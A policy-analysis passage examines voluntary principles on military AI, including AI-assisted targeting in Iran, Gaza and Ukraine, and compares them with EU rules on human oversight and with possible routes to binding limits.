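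According to an assessment cited by CSIS, an American corps using Maven in an earlier exercise matched the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. As a rough illustration, 20 people who did nothing but review targets around the clock could spend about 29 minutes of one person's time on each of 1,000 targets a day, compared with 48 hours for 2,000 people.

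The real figures for Iran could be very different. The number of reviewers is secret, and planners had probably examined many of the first day's targets before the war. Staff also used to spend much of their time collecting data from separate systems, which software does well. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgment, but it gives evidence only about speed and staffing, not errors.

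### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Klare puts the death toll at more than 170, while a UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime.

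The building had once belonged to the military base next door. Defense One (2026) reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found it was fenced off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016. American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school.

Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarises those findings, but its headline overstates AI's role, since the officials named several causes.

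According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision. Both statements can be true, because decision-support systems normally make recommendations to a person who then decides.

Defense One argues that Maven let the targeting process move faster than people could validate it. Speed is only part of the explanation, because the maps had been wrong for about a decade and slower methods had not corrected them. But an analyst with recent images and enough time would have had a good chance of noticing a school. The American command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software may be good at comparing old maps with new images, but adding another program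 does not give the officer more time to validate a target.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the strike bears on at least five of the Declaration's measures. None of them clearly rules out what happened.

| Reported problem | Relevant measure | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Old intelligence and images | F (auditable data sources) | Staff must be able to audit the data, but nothing requires the data to be current |
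| Errors that nobody caught before use | I (testing throughout a system's life) | Each state sets its own standard, and a test of the software may not include the maps |
| Overreliance on AI | E (care) and G (training) | Trained staff can still rely on it too much, and "appropriate" care has no minimum |
| Cuts to staff who protect civilians | B (law and civilian protection) | States need only "consider" using AI to protect civilians better |

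The United States could therefore argue that it kept its political commitments, whatever the strike's legality under humanitarian law.

### Gaza and Ukraine

The best-known figures on review time come from Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the person was a man, although they knew the program was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described its systems as tools for analysts.

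Outsiders cannot check the officers' claims, but the claims are specific and come from several people who say they used the program. If the claims are accurate, the case is most relevant to measures E and G, because 20 seconds leaves little time for care or for "context-informed judgments". However, Israel has not been among the Declaration's known endorsers, so it has not promised to follow either measure.

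In Ukraine, both sides were using AI to analyse battlefield data by early 2024, with humans still involved in the decisions, according to CISSM. Its account gives no figures for volume, review time or errors. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike.

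### American policy in 2026

The Trump administration's policy is to adopt military AI quickly and with few restrictions beyond the law. Its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, Just Security reports. The strategy calls for "hard-nosed realism" instead of "utopian idealism" and restricts AI only to "any lawful use". In March the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own budget line, and the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for 2027. Pentagon policy still required humans to select all targets that month, according to Defense One. The strategy gives officials little encouragement to define a narrow use for each system, as measure H asks, but it does not formally contradict the Declaration, because the department could still define such uses while accepting "any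 lawful use" in its contracts.

The administration's dispute with Anthropic shows how little it accepts outside limits. According to CSIS, the company refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon declared it a "Supply Chain Risk", which requires military suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional in August, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

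### What the record cannot show

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* sets up no inspections or complaints body, so the families in Minab cannot take a case to the endorsing states, and those states have no agreed way to demand the Pentagon's findings. The Pentagon began investigating the strike in March and interviewed service members, but its results were still secret in July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. It had still not published the inquiry in late October.

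The most useful missing number is how often officers reject a program's recommendations. Suppose officers approved strikes on 13,000 targets. If the program had recommended 40,000, that would suggest the officers were making a real selection, though not necessarily a good one. If it had recommended 13,100, either the recommendations were excellent or the officers were barely checking them.

Public evidence is also skewed towards failures. Reporters can visit a destroyed school, but they are unlikely to hear of a strike that an officer cancelled because a recommendation looked wrong. Many mistakes probably stay hidden too, because outsiders cannot reach the site or learn whether software was involved.

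Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since details of how a program recognises a missile launcher would help an enemy hide one. A Chinese analyst quoted by Geopolitechs argues that military secrets make international rules on AI extremely difficult to verify. But publishing the rejection rate for a finished campaign would reveal much less than publishing the program's code or data, and outsiders would learn far more about human judgment from it than from another statement of principles.

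### The case for shared practice

The Declaration's supporters reply that good practice can spread without inspectors. Mallory Stewart of the State Department told Breaking Defense that a closed meeting lets governments discuss their difficulties. This is plausible, because an official is unlikely to admit in public that a new system failed its tests.

Some evidence supports the argument. One American official said that the plenary had forced governments to decide which agencies should represent them, a small but necessary step for a ministry with no AI policy. The Pentagon's toolkit also gave smaller armed forces material they could copy. Its chief architect, Matthew Kuan Johnson, reported "incredibly positive feedback" from allies. South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom created new policies or bodies later that year.

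Most of the favourable accounts of the plenary come from its organisers, who gave them within days of the meeting. These accounts show that officials liked the material, but they don't show that any army changed a test or a training course as a result. The timing of the later policies fits the argument, but the British instructions clearly had a domestic origin, and South Korea was already building up its defence AI bodies in 2022.

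The argument also depends on governments continuing to meet. Horowitz and Kahn, who support this kind of cooperation, wrote in February 2026 that states were deploying military AI with "a patchwork of haphazard policies—if any". They use this to argue for more exchanges, which may help armies learn. But such haphazard policies also suggest that one plenary and a year of working groups had not spread good practice very far.

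## Whether the principles could become binding limits

None of the military texts yet matches the civilian rules that limit what organisations may leave to AI. Loose wording is only part of the reason, since some civilian rules are worded just as loosely. But civilian rules also list the systems they cover, require records, let an authority inspect them and set a penalty.

### Two civilian rules

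Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions about people. Neither governs how an army fights, so they are useful here only as models for binding limits.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. None of this requires a person to make the decision. A recruiter who accepted all of a system's rankings could arguably still comply, if competent and free to reject them.

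Article 14(5) is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this check where they consider it disproportionate for police, border control and asylum, the civilian uses that most resemble a military checkpoint.

Article 14 also does not apply yet. It will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems was originally 2 August 2026.

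Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In most of these cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

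An organisation could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by hiring someone to approve all of them. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. No military text contains a comparable rule, but by the same reasoning a program's list of targets would count as the decision whenever the approving officer nearly always followed it.

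The table checks the Declaration and the A Coruña text for each part of the two civilian rules.

| Part | AI Act, Article 14 and related articles | GDPR, Article 22 and related articles | Political Declaration | Pathways to Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | Suppliers and the organisations that use the system | The organisation that controls the data | Endorsing states | "All stakeholders", by invitation |
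| Covered system | High-risk systems that the Act lists | Fully automated processing of personal data | All military AI | All military AI, with one paragraph on decision support |
| Protected decision | Acting on a remote biometric match | Decisions with legal or similar effects | None | None, though software should "support, not replace" judgment |
| Records | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Records of processing and proof of compliance | Documentation that a state's own defence staff can audit | Audit trails, with no minimum period |
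| Supervisor | National market surveillance authorities | Data protection authorities and courts | None | None |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | None | None |

Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the duties on logs and incidents. Blue Note Logic, a compliance site, quotes the requirement that users of a system immediately report serious incidents to the supplier and then to the authorities. Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* lists the fines.

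Measure G of the Declaration, on training, is similar to Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Both aim to ensure that people understand a system's limits and the risk of automation bias, and both use the word "appropriate". Copying more of Article 14 into a military text would therefore achieve little. Neither the Declaration nor the A Coruña text protects a decision or allows anyone outside the ministry to ask for the records.

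Supervision would not solve everything, because human oversight is hard to test even in civilian life. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover such requirements. An inspector can check that a stop button works, but checking whether operators remain aware of their own bias is much harder. The paper lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already enforce similar but less specific requirements. Bahrain also co-led the Declaration's working group on testing, so it could have brought civilian experience to that work.

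Fines suit companies better than armies, so a military rule would need other penalties. A state that fined its own defence ministry would only be moving public money around, and both EU laws let each member state decide whether to fine public bodies.

A counterpart for software that recommends targets might look like this:

- The duty falls on the commander who authorises strikes and on the ministry that decides how many staff review targets.
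- The rule covers any program that proposes people or places to attack, except defences against incoming missiles.
- A person must approve each target after checking it against a second, recent source.
- The program records what it displayed, who approved or rejected each target and how long that took.
- A military inspector outside the chain of command can read those records and reports to parliament.
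- If a unit breaks the rule, its commander faces discipline and the unit loses the program until it has fixed the problem.

Governments could do all of this without admitting foreign inspectors or publishing any code. But it would slow their armies down, which is the main reason to doubt that they will agree to it.

### Could voluntary principles grow into this?

The case that they could has five premises:

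1. The texts name a definite decision.
2. The states that matter take part.
3. Others can see when a state breaks the rule.
4. Each state gains from shared restraint.
5. Some body has a mandate to negotiate.

#### A definite decision

The use of nuclear weapons is the only decision these texts clearly identify. The A Coruña paragraph on decision support comes closest to identifying another, but it protects "human judgement" in general. To turn it into a rule, negotiators would first have to choose which decision it covers.

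Supporters can reply that early texts are usually vague and that negotiators add definitions later. The Declaration allows for this, since its endorsers promise to refine the measures or "establish additional measures", in the text that Steene and Jenks reproduce. The reply is fair, but the Declaration became less specific while governments were negotiating it. The November 2023 text dropped the February draft's reference to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The lack of definitions is still the easiest of the five gaps to close, because a few lawyers and officers could draft a workable definition in a week if their governments wanted one.

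#### The states that matter

The United States, China and Russia did not endorse the 2026 summit text. Together they have much of the world's military power, and a limit that none of them accepts would not bind the armies with the most capable software.

It would still cover many other states. Thirty-five states had endorsed that text by the summit's closing day, and Spain's later list has 45 names, including France, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Ukraine. These states buy enough equipment to influence what companies build. If Bessent's account of the Trump and Xi conversation is accurate, the absentees also do not reject human involvement in principle.

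Which states need to join depends on the rule. For an agreement on auditing purchased software, the states that buy it matter most, and many of them have endorsed at least one of the texts. A cap on how many targets an officer may approve in a shift would mean little without the United States, whose forces struck more than 1,000 targets in a day. An agreement among willing states could therefore work for modest rules about buying and testing, but not for limits on how the largest armies fight.

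#### Visible breaches

Compliance with binding limits would be hard to verify. An outsider who looks at a bombed building cannot tell whether an officer studied the target for an hour or for ten seconds. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can measure tonnes of chemicals, but a copy of a targeting program fits on a drive, and an engineer can change its settings in minutes. None of the military texts requires states to report anything that would help outsiders check compliance.

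A rule can be binding without foreign inspectors. Humanitarian law has no routine inspections, but states train their soldiers in it and sometimes prosecute those who violate it. An army could use its existing channels for reporting violations to report units that skip their target reviews.

This works only in countries with independent military courts, a free press or an active parliament. A government without them could promise the same limit and ignore it at little risk. Rivals would expect that and be less willing to accept a limit themselves.

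Some limits are also easier to check than others. Outsiders cannot directly observe human judgment, but after a campaign, a state can publish how many AI recommendations its forces rejected. The figures could be false, though journalists and investigators could compare them with the number of strikes.

#### Gains from shared restraint

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Waldersee that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". In this game theory problem, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

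Suppose two rival armies can each either check every target carefully or rush. The invented scores below show how well each army does, with our army's score first.

| | Rival checks | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| We check | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| We rush | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Rushing scores us 4 instead of 3 if the rival checks, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival rushes. So we rush in both cases, the rival reasons the same way, and both armies end up with 2 when they could have had 3 if both had checked.

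Rushing may be worse than the table assumes. A wrong strike wastes a missile, kills people who posed no threat and turns allies against the army that fired. If these harms take 2 points from whichever side rushes, our scores for rushing fall to 2 and 0. Checking is then better whatever the rival does, so an army needs no treaty to make it check. It probably needs no treaty to test its programs and keep records either, because an army that doesn't know its program's error rate is mostly harming itself.

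It is less likely to be true of limits on speed. Brekelmans's dilemma is real for these limits, because a commander who believes that the enemy will move its missile launchers within the hour may accept more errors to hit them in time.

The other answer is for the two armies to face the same choice every year, so that each can promise to check as long as the other does and to rush every year after the other cheats. Cheating then gains an army one point this year but loses it one point in every later year. With the scores above, checking is worthwhile if each government values next year's result at least half as much as this year's.

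The calculation assumes that the other side notices cheating within a year. If it takes two years, the cheater gains twice before losing anything, and the threshold rises to about 71 percent. If it takes five years, the threshold rises to about 87 percent, and few elected governments are that patient. Shared restraint therefore depends heavily on breaches being easy to see, and the secrecy around military software weakens both premises.

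#### A mandate to negotiate

No body has a mandate to negotiate limits on military AI in general. The General Assembly has created only a structured dialogue. The CCW's expert group may "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but only on lethal autonomous weapons. The Declaration's endorsers could agree on new measures among themselves without a mandate, but they have stopped meeting.

A majority in the UN General Assembly could create a mandate for negotiations in one autumn. In committee, 171 states voted for the 2026 resolution, but that vote was for discussions, and some of those states would probably oppose negotiations.

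States may also not be ready to negotiate binding limits, since they would first need to decide their positions on uses such as decision support. When the secretary-general asked for views on autonomous weapons in 2024, 73 states replied. In 2025 only 31 sent views on other military AI. Bruun and colleagues infer that states are better able to address autonomous weapons, or at least have more developed positions on them.

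### Six routes to a binding rule

| Route | Who would be bound | Could it cover software that recommends targets? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National rules and procurement | One state's forces and suppliers | Yes | A later government can rewrite them |
| Alliance standards | Members that adopt them | Yes | NATO decides by consensus |
| Customary law | All states, except those that objected from the start | Yes, in theory | Needs consistent practice that states accept as law |
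| CCW protocol | Parties that accept it | Not under the present mandate | Any party can block it |
| Treaty under a General Assembly mandate | States that join | Yes | Military powers can stay away |
| Treaty among willing states | States that join | Yes | Same, and it lacks the UN's backing |

National rules are the fastest route to binding limits and the only one that needs no agreement with other countries. A defence minister can issue an order, and a soldier who disobeys it can be punished. A ministry can also refuse to buy a targeting program that does not log review times and rejections. If several ministries required this logging in their contracts, a supplier would have good reason to include it in every copy.

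Procurement can also weaken limits on military AI. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" in its contracts and removed a supplier that wanted tighter limits. Because the Pentagon buys so much, it may influence the market more than a dozen more cautious European ministries.

NATO members already share principles and need equipment that works together, so a common testing standard would also have practical benefits. In February 2023 the alliance's review board for data and AI began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. Most members endorsed the A Coruña text. But the United States could block a standard it disliked, in which case a group of European members might have to adopt one on their own.

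Other regions have less to build on. In Southeast Asia, only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had endorsed the Seoul Blueprint by January 2025. RSIS expects that measures such as legal reviews would be difficult to introduce there because ASEAN, the regional organisation, prefers not to interfere in its members' affairs.

#### Why custom is a slow route

Customary law binds states without a treaty. It forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. If most armies had a person verify every recommended target, and said they were legally obliged to, the practice could in time become binding on all states except those that had persistently objected from the start.

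The Declaration makes it harder for the principles to become binding. Steene and Jenks stress that it does not "add any new obligations under international law". A state that has endorsed it and tests its software can say it is following a guideline, so the testing is poor evidence that the state believes it has a legal duty to test. Secrecy is a second obstacle, because states cannot build a common practice on conduct they hide from one another.

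A quicker route to binding limits is to argue that existing law already covers the new technology. Steene and Jenks themselves note that the International Court of Justice has recognised the importance of humanitarian law's basic principles for new technologies. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC make this kind of argument about human control. If courts and enough governments came to agree with them, no new custom would be needed.

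#### The CCW and the ways around it

The CCW's parties need consensus to adopt a protocol, but a protocol binds only the states that later accept it. Russia and the United States could therefore allow one to be adopted and never join. They resisted even a mandate to negotiate, which suggests that they also worry about the political pressure a protocol would create.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate weakened during the last night of the review conference. Under the text on the screen at about 2:00, the parties would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold supports a treaty, and some of the account relies on what delegates said in the corridors, but the final wording is consistent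 with the account.

According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework when it finishes drafting. Bruun and colleagues describe growing support for a two-tier text that would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restrict the rest.

The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote when a few states block consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. It also set up the negotiations that produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. But states can decline to join a treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined that one.

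Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons must now work outside the CCW. There are enough of them to do so. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states in August that were ready to negotiate from the expert group's existing text, and by November 98 supported or were open to a binding instrument. Most have so far preferred to stay in the CCW, presumably because the military powers are there.

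National rules and common procurement clauses look like the most promising way to set binding limits on decision-support systems over the next few years. They are weaker than a treaty, but a ministry can adopt them without waiting for rival states to agree.

### Three precedents

#### The OECD AI Principles

Voluntary AI principles have fed into binding law before. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted non-binding AI principles in May 2019. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 with a definition of AI very close to the OECD's. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* traces the idea of human oversight from the OECD principles to Article 14 of the Act.

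The OECD shares the credit with the European Commission's expert group, which had listed human oversight among its requirements for trustworthy AI in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its principles. The original OECD text used the phrase "capacity for human determination", and the word "oversight" was added only in the 2024 revision. The two organisations were developing similar ideas at the same time.

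Military AI lacks the conditions that made this possible. The EU already had a legislature that could pass a law by majority vote, and companies had to obey that law or leave a large market. Above all, the lawmakers were mostly limiting other people, whereas a government that accepts a limit on military AI restricts itself. No international legislature can impose such a limit on a government that refuses it.

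#### The UN cyber norms

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report. That same day hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

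The next expert group failed to agree on a report in 2017. All UN members reaffirmed the norms in 2021 and agreed in 2025 to create a permanent forum to discuss them. The norms are still voluntary more than a decade after the original report.

The cyber norms have had some use, because a government that accuses another of an attack can point to a standard that both accepted. But the precedent is discouraging for military AI, which starts from a worse position because three of the major powers did not endorse the A Coruña text, while all of them accepted the cyber norms. The victim of a cyberattack can also examine the damaged computers and complain, whereas checking whether an army broke a limit on delegation would require access to its headquarters, which victims do not have.

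#### The mine ban

The mine ban treaty followed a disappointing result in the CCW, whose parties agreed in May 1996 only to restrict anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada invited governments to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. They adopted a text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that did not require consensus, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December. The treaty entered into force in March 1999.

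The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it still worked well for a long time. More than 160 states joined, and they destroyed over 55 million stored mines. Some states that stayed out also changed their behaviour. American forces, for example, had almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines by the time the treaty took effect.

The limits of this success have become clear since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. All of them except Finland are also known to be missing from the A Coruña list of endorsers. States that border a likely enemy seem to doubt any limit, binding or not, that the enemy has not accepted.

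Mines are also much easier to ban than software that recommends targets. A mine is a single object with one purpose, officials can count and destroy stockpiles, and many generals thought they could do without mines. The software has no stockpile, shares most of its parts with harmless programs, and is becoming central to how the strongest armies fight.

The closest equivalent to the mine ban would be a treaty against autonomous weapons that target people. An anti-personnel mine is a crude weapon of this kind, since it goes off without further human intervention, whether the victim is a soldier or a child. A treaty among willing states might stigmatise newer autonomous weapons that target people before they become common. There is no similar opportunity with decision-support systems, which armies already use and defend.

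### Do voluntary norms hinder a treaty?

Stop Killer Robots accused the United States of using the Declaration to undermine a treaty on autonomous weapons. The charge is plausible because a voluntary text gives a government something to sign when voters or allies demand action, and it supports the claim that existing law is enough. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* notes that the United States tries "to facilitate, not prohibit" military AI, consistent with its position in the CCW.

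The same note also records that in May 2023, three months after presenting the Declaration, the United States joined six allies in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons, including prohibitions, in the CCW. The articles were based on existing humanitarian law, which treaty supporters considered far too little, but the proposal counts against the charge because it dealt with the weapons themselves.

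On the available numbers, the Declaration does not appear to have drawn its endorsers away from a treaty. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 CCW parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, according to Bruun and colleagues. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties. France and Austria, which had both endorsed the Declaration, were among the original 42. Austria and New Zealand, another endorser, were also among the seven states that proposed formal treaty negotiations in November 2026.

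These figures do not show whether support would have grown faster without the Declaration. They also address only part of the criticism, because a text could give a treaty's opponents an argument even if it did not change its supporters' minds. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions in November. By then it had suspended work on the voluntary norms it had written.

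Defenders of voluntary norms reply that such norms can cover states and uses that a treaty would not. The argument about uses is strong, because the treaty under discussion would cover only autonomous weapons. RSIS adds that a binding agreement may not come soon, "if at all", so managing the risks may depend on norms that deter bad behaviour in the meantime.

The point about states was stronger in 2023, when the United States and China both endorsed the first REAIM text. Neither endorsed the third, so it lacks the main advantage a voluntary text had over a treaty, which was that the military powers would accept it.

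The secretary-general's 2025 report records another objection some governments have to voluntary texts: initiatives outside the UN, though useful, risk fragmentation and could undermine more inclusive efforts. The report also lists a Paris declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons, G7 statements and a Chinese initiative on AI governance. A small foreign ministry has to follow all of these with the same few diplomats who would negotiate a treaty.

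The Declaration states that it will not prejudice talks in other forums, and nothing in it prevents an endorser from joining a treaty. The campaigners have a better case against what the United States and Russia did in Geneva. Russia has never endorsed the Declaration and would probably have refused to "negotiate" in November 2026 even if the Declaration did not exist.
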